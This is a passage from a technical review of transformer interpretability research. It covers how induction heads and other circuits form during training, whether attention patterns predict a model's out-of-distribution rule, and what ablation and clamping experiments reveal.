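Their main theorem gives two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R$ is below the lower threshold, the trained model copies the right token for every combination of gaps that fits within the maximum sequence length. If $R$ is above the upper one, the model fails on at least some sequences with unequal gaps. The theorem doesn't give the exact constants, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. A second theorem extends the result to finite training sets. The number of examples its proof requires grows at least in proportion to the number of equally likely gap lengths.

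Long gaps lower the ratio more efficiently than a wide range of gaps that starts with short ones. Suppose there are ten triggers, the threshold is exactly 1/10, and all gap lengths in the data are equally likely. If the gaps start at 1, the data needs 12,367 different lengths to reach the threshold, because the link for a gap of 1 is much stronger than the others. If the gaps start at 10, 17 lengths (10 to 26) are enough, because their links are fairly similar in strength.

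The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues prove that using gaps from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, each with a probability proportional to its length, brings the ratio down to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ with the least computation. The value of $q_\ell/\ell$ is then the same for every gap. With ten triggers, for example, a gap of 10 would be ten times as common as a gap of 1.

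### Which errors the models make

To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained the simplified model on 8,192 sequences for each range of gaps between 3 and 15 and tested it on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise with the longest gap in training, and models with more triggers needed a wider range to succeed.

Two kinds of wrong answer help identify the rule that produced them. In the first, the model outputs the token in the middle of the sequence, which would be correct if the gaps were equal. In the second, it outputs the token at the answer position for the shortest training gap, wherever the second trigger is. A cross term could cause the second error because it links the trigger token directly to the answer positions from training, and short gaps contribute most to this term. The first error was most common when the range of gaps was narrow, and both became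 rarer as the longest gap increased. The error counts include some cases where the shortcut's answer happened to be right.

A more realistic experiment used AdamW to train all the weights of a three-layer model together. The model had MLPs, separate query and key matrices and one trigger, and it received no ready-made information about previous tokens. Training on wider ranges of gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both errors, but the transition was less sharp than in the simplified model. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) also reports a gradual effect. Training on more distances improved performance outside the training range, but less than proportionally. The data couldn't rule out a minimum diversity below which models don't generalize at all.

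Kawata and colleagues' experiments, like their proof, compare models trained on different data, so they don't show a model switching rules. The three-layer runs stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, which left little chance to see a later switch. Chou and Hoang saw two-layer models give up a positional shortcut in the parity puzzle. A late switch seems less likely in Kawata and colleagues' task, because no sequence with equal gaps contradicts the positional shortcut there.

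Another limitation of the theory is that it builds in the previous-token information, which an ordinary transformer has to learn to provide before an induction head is of much use. The positional shortcut doesn't depend on that step, so it may have an advantage that the max-sum ratio leaves out.

### From counting to induction within one run

Researchers can watch a model change rules within a single run by training it on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences from random chains with two or three states. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

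A simple rule predicts each state according to how often it has appeared so far. In the sequence *a b a b c a b a*, half the states are *a*, so this rule gives *a* the highest probability. A better rule uses only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The current state is *a*, and *b* followed all three earlier occurrences, so this rule favors *b*. A statistical induction head carries out the second rule by attending to every state that came after an earlier *a* and averaging them.

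Counting does worse than the induction rule even on the training data, so it isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, and the loss always favors moving on to induction. Edelman and colleagues' models first predicted all states equally, then stayed close to the counting rule for a long time before switching rapidly to induction. On a sample sequence, attention was uniform at first. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous state and the second to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One-layer models never switched to induction.

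To find out whether the counting stage helped, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where the frequencies carried no useful information. These models learned induction much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the simple rule delays the better one, although the new data also changed the early gradients in other ways. But in Chou and Hoang's two-layer models, an informative shortcut helped, perhaps by teaching them parity, whereas counting states doesn't teach the first layer to look at the previous position.

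### Four circuits for the same task

If the training sequences come from a limited set of chains, a model can also memorise the chains. It uses the current sequence to recognise which chain produced it, and recalls that chain's probabilities. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of ten-state chains from 4 to 2,048 and identified four rules from the models' predictions. A model could calculate its prediction from the current sequence alone or recall a training chain, and in each case it could use frequencies or transitions.

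In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced this pattern and traced a circuit for each rule in a two-layer transformer, with an attention block and an MLP in each layer.

| Rule | First attention layer | Second attention layer | How the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Averages the whole sequence | Little or no role | The first MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction |
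| Recall from frequencies | Averages the whole sequence | Little or no role | Both MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state to recall a chain |
| Induction | Reads the previous state | Reads what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The second MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| Recall from transitions | Reads the previous state | Averages all the pairs of neighboring states | The second MLP combines this average with the current state to recall a chain |

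The first layer attends in the same way for induction and for recall from transitions, so only the second layer's attention pattern distinguishes them.

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues applied mean ablation to one connection between components at a time, averaging over 512 sequences. They kept the connections whose removal changed the predictions most and ablated all the others together. They then added and removed single connections to check that each circuit was sufficient and necessary. For recall from transitions, the method worked less well on models trained on 64 or 128 chains, whose circuits needed many more connections to perform well.

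Patching gives separate evidence for this last circuit, including in those two models. Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain, so this output must identify the chain. To follow the circuits at checkpoints they had not ablated or patched, they measured attention, which changed at about the same times as the predictions.

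### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Gibson and colleagues use a much smaller model to explain the sudden switch from counting to induction. Its behavior depends mainly on two parameters. $\delta$ controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the second layer attends to matches to the current state. Both are close to zero during the counting stage. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss is almost flat.

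Small statistical biases in the data start both parameters growing. For instance, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left. Attending to the previous state therefore improves the predictions a little even before the second layer can use it for matching, so $\delta$ starts to rise. When Gibson and colleagues removed this bias by resampling the second-to-last state, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time instead of steadily from the start, as their theory predicted. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax sharpens attention and the loss falls quickly, although the weights have been moving towards this point for some time.

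### A race between memorising and generalizing

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, nearly all models started by counting. What they did next depended on the number of training chains and the length of training:

| Training chains | Order of rules |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Counting, recall from frequencies, recall from transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting, induction, eventually recall from transitions |
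| More than about 7,000 | Counting, induction |

The lower threshold seems to come from a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. Above the threshold, the time a model needs to form an induction head doesn't depend on the number of chains, because every chain provides evidence for the same matching rule. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. Similarly, in the trigger-copying task, all the gaps strengthen one trigger match, but each gap has its own position link. Near the threshold, runs on the same distribution of chains had different outcomes. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

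Two changes to training support this explanation. Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction circuit by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state, which roughly doubled the number of chains needed for induction. When they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, the number needed rose about tenfold. The first change is the cleaner test because it doesn't give the model any new information.

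The circuit that gets ahead can also slow down its rival. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate this effect for a two-layer transformer that predicts which token follows another. Common tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorise. Rare tokens never recur in training, so only an induction head can predict their partners. If a fraction $f_r$ of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner a fraction $f_v$ of the time, a fully confident memorising circuit multiplies the induction head's gradient by

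$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v.$$

The factor is the share of examples that memory gets wrong or can't answer. If both fractions are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the push towards induction is about five times weaker. The actual effect should be somewhat milder, because unusual partners stop the model from becoming fully confident in its memory. Repetition strengthens the push. Musat and colleagues prove that if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long sequence, the induction head's gradient is about $b$ times larger.

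The data doesn't determine every detail of the circuit. In a three-layer version of Musat and colleagues' model, an induction head can use any two of the three layers. The initial weights determined which pair it used, and a small change in those weights could lead to a different pair.

Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold seems to depend on how much the model can store. Between the two thresholds, induction forms first, but recall from transitions eventually replaces it because it gives a lower training loss. A model that has memorised the possible chains can identify one from a short sequence, whereas induction needs many more observations to estimate all the probabilities accurately. Recall then fails on chains that weren't in training. They estimated the upper threshold at about 7,000 chains by extrapolating how long the induction stage lasted, and at about 5,000 by extrapolating the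 share of chains that models memorised. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

The amount of diversity needed depends on the model as well as the data. Park and colleagues found that a model with vectors four times as long needed 16 times as many chains before the induction rule appeared. They attribute this to faster memorising in the larger model. If so, data diverse enough to produce induction in a small model can lead a larger one to memorise instead.

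## Can attention patterns reveal a model's rule without causing it?

Gibson and colleagues followed circuits through training partly by watching attention patterns, and Chou and Hoang describe the move away from the shortcut partly in terms of how much attention the largest number receives. Both groups treat a head's attention as a guide to the model's rule. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on their 270 bracket classifiers. Certain attention patterns predicted how a model would treat unfamiliar strings, but removing some of these patterns made the model follow the predicted rule more closely.

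### Counting and nesting

The depth at any point in a string of brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. A string passes the counting rule if its final depth is zero. It passes the nesting rule if its depth also never falls below zero, so any position with negative depth is a violation.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
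|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `())` | 1, 0, −1 | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Valid | Invalid | OOD test only |

Some invalid training strings contain violations, but a model never needs to check for them, because counting already gets every training string right.

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, half of them valid, and each model was trained on every string five times. The OOD test had 1,000 strings like `))((`. Li and colleagues scored it by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts brackets gets 0%.

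The 270 models were split evenly among one, two and three layers. No one-layer model learned to check nesting. Most two-layer models came close to the nesting rule, with accuracies clustering around 90%, while the three-layer models ranged from pure counting to nearly perfect nesting. Only three of the 270 models rejected every OOD string, so most models described here as following the nesting rule follow it only approximately. Models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training task, and their ordinary accuracy would not have shown the change.

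### Heads that track depth

These models answer at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues examined the attention from that marker to each bracket. A head tracks depth on a string if a single cut-off separates its attention weights on violations from those on all other brackets. On `))((`, weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05 would pass because the first three brackets are violations and each receives more attention than the last. If the third weight were 0.04, the head would fail. A head qualifies as depth-tracking if it passes on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

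Nearly all the depth-tracking heads were of two kinds. A violation-detecting head attends more to violations, whatever the rest of the string looks like. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the string's final depth is below zero, and more to the other positions otherwise. On `())`, which ends at −1, both kinds of head attend more to the last bracket. On `))((`, which ends at zero, a violation-detecting head attends more to the first three brackets and a sign-matching head attends more to the fourth.

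Among the models with a depth-tracking head on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching kind, 9% had only the violation-detecting kind and 8% had both. None of these heads was in the first layer. That makes sense, because a QK circuit can select positions by depth only after an earlier layer has computed each position's depth from all the brackets before it.

A head's type can change between familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. On the OOD strings, 23% of the depth-tracking heads no longer met the depth-tracking criterion, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved as violation detectors.

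### How well the heads predict the rule

Of the models that had a depth-tracking head on in-distribution data, 96% followed the nesting rule on the out-of-distribution strings. The absence of such a head is a less reliable sign that a model doesn't follow the rule, because 32% of the models that followed it had no depth-tracking head.

These figures partly reflect the number of layers. One-layer models had neither depth-tracking heads nor the nesting rule, so knowing only the number of layers would have been enough to make many of the same predictions. To separate the heads' predictive value from that of layer count, Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out models. They used AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing.

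| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone were the best predictor on random held-out models. The second test gives a better estimate of what attention adds, because it compares models with the same depth and weight decay, so those settings can't be used to predict differences between them. The attention head still had moderate predictive power in that test.

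The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't use nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the depth-tracking heads. The heads' success is therefore weak evidence that depth-tracking correctly describes what these models do. But the heads have an advantage that the scores don't reflect, because a researcher could have guessed in advance that depth-tracking would accompany the nesting rule. The statistics became useful only after a classifier was trained on 150 models whose OOD behaviour was already known.

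### What happens when attention becomes uniform

Li and colleagues tested whether the models relied on these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. OOD accuracy fell in models whose heads were violation-detecting on the OOD strings and rose in models whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. Replacing each head's pattern with its average over the OOD test set gave the same result. Ablating one head at a time changed accuracy in the same directions, but by less.

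Because the right answer to every OOD string is "invalid", the rise could have come from the ablation simply making the models reject more strings of every kind. The ID results count against this explanation. Half the ID strings are valid, and the ablation lowered ID accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, so the ablated models must still have accepted nearly all the properly nested strings while rejecting more of the badly nested ones.

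It may seem odd that a model can recognise nesting without choosing where to read. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate correctly nested strings of any length. A similar method works for classification. Count each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and ignore the start and end markers. If each position in the first layer averages everything up to that point, the results are:

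| String | First-layer averages | Violations marked by the MLP | Second-layer average of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `))((` | −1, −1, −1/3, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 |
| `(())` | 1, 1, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An average below zero means the depth is negative, so the MLP can mark the violations. Any result above zero in the last column means the string is badly nested.

This sketch also suggests why the two kinds of head respond differently to ablation. Suppose the second-layer head writes the average of the marks it reads. On `))((`, a sign-matching head that reads only the fourth bracket outputs 0, as if the string were properly nested. Uniform attention raises the output to 3/4 and exposes the violation. A violation-detecting head outputs 1 on the same string, and uniform attention lowers its output to 3/4. The drop is largest in long strings with few violations. With one violation among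 20 brackets, the output falls from 1 to 1/20.

Attention patterns can't show whether the trained heads work this way, because that depends on what their OV circuits write. Li and colleagues offer two other possibilities. Sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or they may do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on unfamiliar ones. The second is compatible with the sketch, since a sign-matching head reads the violations in training strings that end below zero.

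The contrast between the two kinds of head depends on sorting them by their behaviour on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on ID data instead, ablating either kind tended to lower OOD accuracy. This may be partly because some sign-matching heads become violation detectors on OOD strings. Both kinds of head were associated with the nesting rule whichever data was used to sort them, so a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it. But this doesn't mean that the typical sign-matching head found on ID data suppresses nesting.

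### Why the same ablation has different effects on different data

Across models, the ablation's effect on in-distribution accuracy correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on out-of-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that make up for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

The task design alone may explain much of this. Every ID string can be classified by counting, and uniform attention is well suited to counting, so a model could lose its whole nesting mechanism without making any more mistakes on ID data. The correlation is also likely to be low because ID accuracy hardly changed in most models, which leaves little variation to correlate with the OOD effects.

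If ablating a head does no harm on ID data, that is poor evidence that the head plays no part in the intended rule. This is less of a problem in the parity task when the training data contains anti-shortcut examples, because some of the damage shows up on those examples. In the bracket task, and in any other task where the shortcut fits all the training data, researchers have to measure ablation's effects on inputs where the two rules give different answers.

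### What an attention pattern leaves out

Wen and colleagues trained models to generate strings with two types of bracket, such as `[()]`. To choose the correct closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Most of the trained models lacked the expected pattern of a head attending to that bracket, although all of them were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training.

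Their attention patterns also varied widely with the random starting weights. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on the same string was 2.27, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When the researchers restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to arise because the first layer is otherwise free to pass on other information.

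Wen and colleagues derive a condition that matters for this restricted kind of model. Inserting a matched pair such as `()` doesn't change which bracket should come next, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. A bracket's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the OV circuit's output for it. An opening bracket with weight 0.2 and output 1 cancels a closing bracket with weight 0.1 and output −2. Weights of 0.1 and 0.1 with outputs of 1 and −1 also cancel. Very different attention patterns can meet the condition, and checking it requires looking at the QK and OV circuits together. In the restricted models, accuracy on strings about 16 times longer than those in training tended to be lower when the cancellation was less exact.

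These results limit what a researcher can infer from one model's attention, but they don't contradict the correlations in the bracket classifiers. Li and colleagues test only whether a certain pattern is more common in models that follow the nesting rule. If a model can also follow that rule with almost uniform attention, some of those models should lack the pattern, and about a third do.

### A predictive head that ablation barely affects

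Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 models trained to turn statements into questions using Qin and colleagues' procedure. Each model had six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on ID sentences, where moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same question as moving the main one.

The predictive head in this task is in one of the first three layers. Just before the model starts the question, the head puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and they were more likely than the others to move the main auxiliary on OOD sentences (*p* = 0.007). The difference persisted when the researchers varied both cut-offs. The head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general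 attention statistics.

Ablating these heads changed almost nothing. Replacing their attention patterns with average patterns raised the models' average probability for the main auxiliary on OOD sentences by 0.002, and replacing them with uniform attention lowered it by 0.007. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero and rule out average changes of more than about two percentage points. ID accuracy stayed perfect. Other heads may have compensated, as with Singh and colleagues' induction heads, so the near-zero effect doesn't show that the ablated heads contributed nothing.

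Li and colleagues call this a main-auxiliary-detecting head, but the main auxiliary is always the first one in ID sentences, so a head that looked for the first auxiliary would also meet the criterion. This ambiguity may partly explain why quite a few models had the head without following the intended rule. The bracket task is more informative here because its ID strings include violations that a head could detect.

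In the bracket models, ablation strengthened the rule that the heads predicted. This more surprising result didn't recur in the question models, so Li and colleagues present it as proof that such a case exists, not as a general pattern.

### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues argue that predicting what a model will do on new inputs is itself a form of understanding. They would accept an explanation that correctly predicts behaviour on unseen data, even if it identifies no working part of the mechanism, as well as explanations that pass intervention tests. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be more informative than editing one gene because an edit may disturb unrelated processes. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the bracket study, had already challenged the view that only causal interventions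 can explain a model's behaviour.

The main worry about this approach is that a predictor may stop working when the models change. A head that doesn't cause the rule can predict it only if something else links the two. In the bracket models, the first layer might compute depth, which the rest of the model could use to check nesting, while a later head attends by depth as a side effect. Any change to the architecture or training that removed the side effect would leave the rule in place and make the prediction wrong. For instance, Wen and colleagues trained models with permanently uniform attention that generated nested strings with over 99% accuracy. If someone trained bracket classifiers in the same way, none could have a depth-tracking head, so looking for one wouldn't help identify the classifiers that check nesting.

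Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a more general version of this objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They are responding to researchers who would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that such success supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would work equally well on the chosen task but fail elsewhere. They point to accurate probes that fail when the inputs change.

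Joshi and colleagues don't treat interventions as a guarantee either. An ablation shows only what happens under the tested conditions, and they note that a circuit found this way can be brittle on other inputs. In the bracket models, for example, the effects of ablation on in-distribution data poorly predicted its effects on out-of-distribution data. The disagreement is therefore more about how far correlational or interventional evidence extends beyond the cases tested, and less about which kind to prefer.

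The evidence on that question is modest for the depth-tracking heads. They remained predictive when depth and weight decay changed, though their predictive power dropped from 0.85 to 0.73. However, all the models shared the same training strings and basic architecture.

### Do causal features predict better?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares causal and non-causal ways of predicting which individual answers a language model will get wrong. The experiments mainly use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, so an algorithm for it has to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

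To find which part of the model's activations carries these intermediate results, the researchers swap activations between inputs and check that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they copy the relevant activations from that question into several others that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers again change as predicted, the model has probably computed the intermediate results properly, and the researchers predict that its answer to the new question is right. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

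The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on the price task, with the usual dollar format and after a change of currency format.

| Predictor | Usual format | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the causal activations | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

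The two probes did best on familiar questions and lost most of their advantage when the format changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less. Across all five tasks, it was the best predictor in eight of ten out-of-distribution conditions.

A probe on the causal activations reached only 0.69 on the price task, so most of the gain there came from the method rather than the choice of activations. Across all ten OOD conditions, the same kind of probe averaged about 0.78 on causal activations and 0.71 on the last token. The difference came mainly from two of the five tasks. On two others, where researchers know less about the mechanism, the two probes did almost equally well.

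Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, so a causal role wasn't enough for good prediction either. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

These results support the worry about non-causal predictors, but they concern a different problem from the bracket study. Huang and colleagues predict when one model will fail to carry out a known algorithm, while the bracket study predicts which of two algorithms a new model has learned when every model gives the same answers on in-distribution data.

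*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the second problem. It ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would recognise objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each type of object, the researchers extracted the circuit that the model used in each training style. A model scored highly if it used similar circuits for the same object across styles and different circuits for different objects. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy in the unfamiliar style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of similarity between activations.

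Ordinary accuracy on held-out images in the training styles reached 0.73, so the circuits added less than the comparison with activation measures suggests. The score is also a correlation across models, and Banerjee and colleagues didn't change the circuits to see whether OOD accuracy would follow. Their result suggests that a circuit's stability across familiar conditions can be a useful predictor. This stability is a different property from how much damage removing the circuit does.

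The bracket models would allow a direct comparison, and Li and colleagues have released the weights. A researcher could rank held-out models by whether they have a depth-tracking head, then rank them again by how much ablating their heads changes their ID answers. The second ranking should probably use the logit difference, particularly on invalid strings that contain violations, because ablation barely changes accuracy on ID data.

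## What can be learned by intervening while the model trains?

Ablating a head in a saved checkpoint can't show why the head formed, or whether the model could have learned the same rule without it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes one way ablation can mislead. A head may form early, lose its purpose later and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. Conversely, a head that speeds up learning may have almost no effect once training ends.

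Singh and colleagues found that the eight second-layer heads in their image-labelling transformer were largely redundant once training had finished, but that having all eight sped up training. When they trained the model from scratch with seven of these heads switched off throughout, it still learned the task, whichever head they left on, but took longer.

### From checkpoints to clamping

Singh and colleagues argue that repeating the same ablation at every checkpoint gives correlational evidence about learning, even though each ablation is an intervention. Plotting the effect over time shows how a component developed during an ordinary run, but not whether that development influenced the rest of the network.

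Clamping holds chosen activations at fixed or ideal values from the first training step while the rest of the network learns. The idea comes from optogenetics, a technique that lets neuroscientists control particular neurons with light. If the rest of the network learns much faster when one part is supplied ready-made, the lack of that part had been slowing it down.

Clamping activations avoids a problem with freezing some of the weights at their final values. Heads in different layers pass information through particular directions in the residual stream, and these directions depend on the random seed. In an experiment that froze a finished first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same seed.

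### Five steps and three parts

In the labelling task, if letters stand for characters and digits for their labels, the right answer to *A 0 B 1 A* is 0. Of the five possible labels, the model soon learns to guess between the two in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy stays at that level for a while, then induction heads form and the loss drops suddenly to almost zero.

Singh and colleagues break the induction circuit into five steps:

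| Step | What happens | In *A 0 B 1 A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first-layer head attends to the previous token | The position holding 0 reads *A* |
| 2 | The head copies that token into the residual stream | The position holding 0 now records that *A* came before it |
| 3 | A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream | The query comes from the last *A*, the key from the recorded *A* and the value from 0 |
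| 4 | The head matches the query to the key | The last *A* attends to the position holding 0 |
| 5 | The head copies the value to the output | The model answers 0 |

They clamped combinations of these steps in a network with a single active second-layer head. To clamp matching, for example, they made the head put all its attention on the correct label. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as the model's scores for those answers.

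| Steps supplied ready-made | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | A long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about three-eighths as long |
| 5 and the value part of 3 | The previous-token steps and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
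| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key parts of 3 | Copying | A smooth exponential |

They conclude that the sudden drop comes from the model learning three parts together: the previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 and the query and key parts of step 3) and copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3). Earlier work focused on the previous-token layer and matching, and researchers often assumed that copying was easy. The evidence for matching and copying is more direct than the evidence for the previous-token layer, because none of the clamps left that layer as the only part the model still had to learn.

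### Why joint learning is sudden

A toy model shows how three parts that each learn smoothly can produce a plateau and a sudden drop. Each part is a vector, and the model has to get the product of all three right:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}\,b_j^{*}\,c_k^{*} - a_i\,b_j\,c_k\right)^2.$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The gradient for *a* contains *b* and *c* as factors, so *a* hardly moves while *b* and *c* are small. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle, meaning the loss is flat there but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size *ε* in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. With only two vectors, the decrease would be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger.

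The effect is easy to calculate if each vector is a single number that starts at 0.01 and has a target of 1. Then *a* grows at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$. Clamping *b* or *c* means setting it to 1 from the start. The times below are training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Numbers still learning | Initial growth rate of *a* | Time for *a* to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.0001 | 98 |
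| *a* and *b* | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| *a* | 0.99 | 0.7 |

When all three learn, *a* takes 98 units of time to reach 0.5 but only another 1.4 to reach 0.9. The same logic applies in Gibson and colleagues' two-parameter model, where neither attention pattern helped much without the other.

A checkpoint from the toy model can also mislead a researcher about which part is slow to learn. In the ordinary run, *a* grows slowly because *b* and *c* are small. If *b* and *c* are set to 1 from the start, *a* gets halfway in only 0.7 units of time. But at time 50 in the ordinary run, *a* is still only 0.02, so a researcher who set *b* and *c* to 1 at that checkpoint would find *a* almost unlearned and might conclude that it was the slow part.

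The transformer behaved similarly. When the researchers gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, copying still seemed to appear suddenly. Copying developed smoothly only when they clamped the pattern throughout training.

### Which part the data slows down

Isolating parts of the circuit by clamping also helps explain why some datasets delay induction heads. Using more classes of character or more labels postponed the sudden drop in loss, and the ordinary loss curves looked similar in both cases. Clamping showed that more classes slowed matching but not copying, presumably because the head had to tell more characters apart. More labels slowed copying and left matching about as fast as before.

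When Singh and colleagues clamped only the previous-token layer, both changes slowed learning, so they couldn't have identified which part was responsible from that experiment. The results mostly held across five initial seeds, although in some ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

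### Conditions that ordinary training never meets

Clamping gives the network an ideal component at a time when it would normally have a poor one or none. The rest of the network may then learn something it would never learn otherwise. In one test, Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the *wrong* label. The model still learned the task smoothly, by copying both labels from the sequence and then subtracting the wrong one. The researchers didn't see this circuit in ordinary training with five labels, and suggest that imperfect versions of it work too unreliably for training to build on them.

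A clamp can also change how hard the task is. The clamp for the previous-token layer keeps each token separate from the record of the token before it, whereas in an ordinary run the two share the residual stream. This makes the second layer's task easier than usual, which may explain some of the faster learning. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token made learning much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. The three-part account fits all the clamped runs, but the size of the speed-up from clamping a part isn't a reliable measure of how much that part delays learning in an ordinary run.

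An intervention similar to clamping also works at a larger scale. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a built-in copying head to language models with 1.7 billion parameters. In a test with 128 tokens, the rest of the network had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, although the new models copied better. This suggests that the need to copy produces many of the usual induction heads.

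### Discouraging one kind of attention

Chen and colleagues influenced a circuit without holding its activations fixed. They trained BERT, a 12-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its heads come to attend from a word to others it is grammatically related to. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". This syntactic attention appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

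The order of events suggests that one leads to the other, but a comparison of finished models does not. Across 25 versions of BERT trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. To test for a causal link, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strongest attention from any head to a grammatically linked pair of words, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention, and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Guessing gives 50% on the grammar test.

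| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

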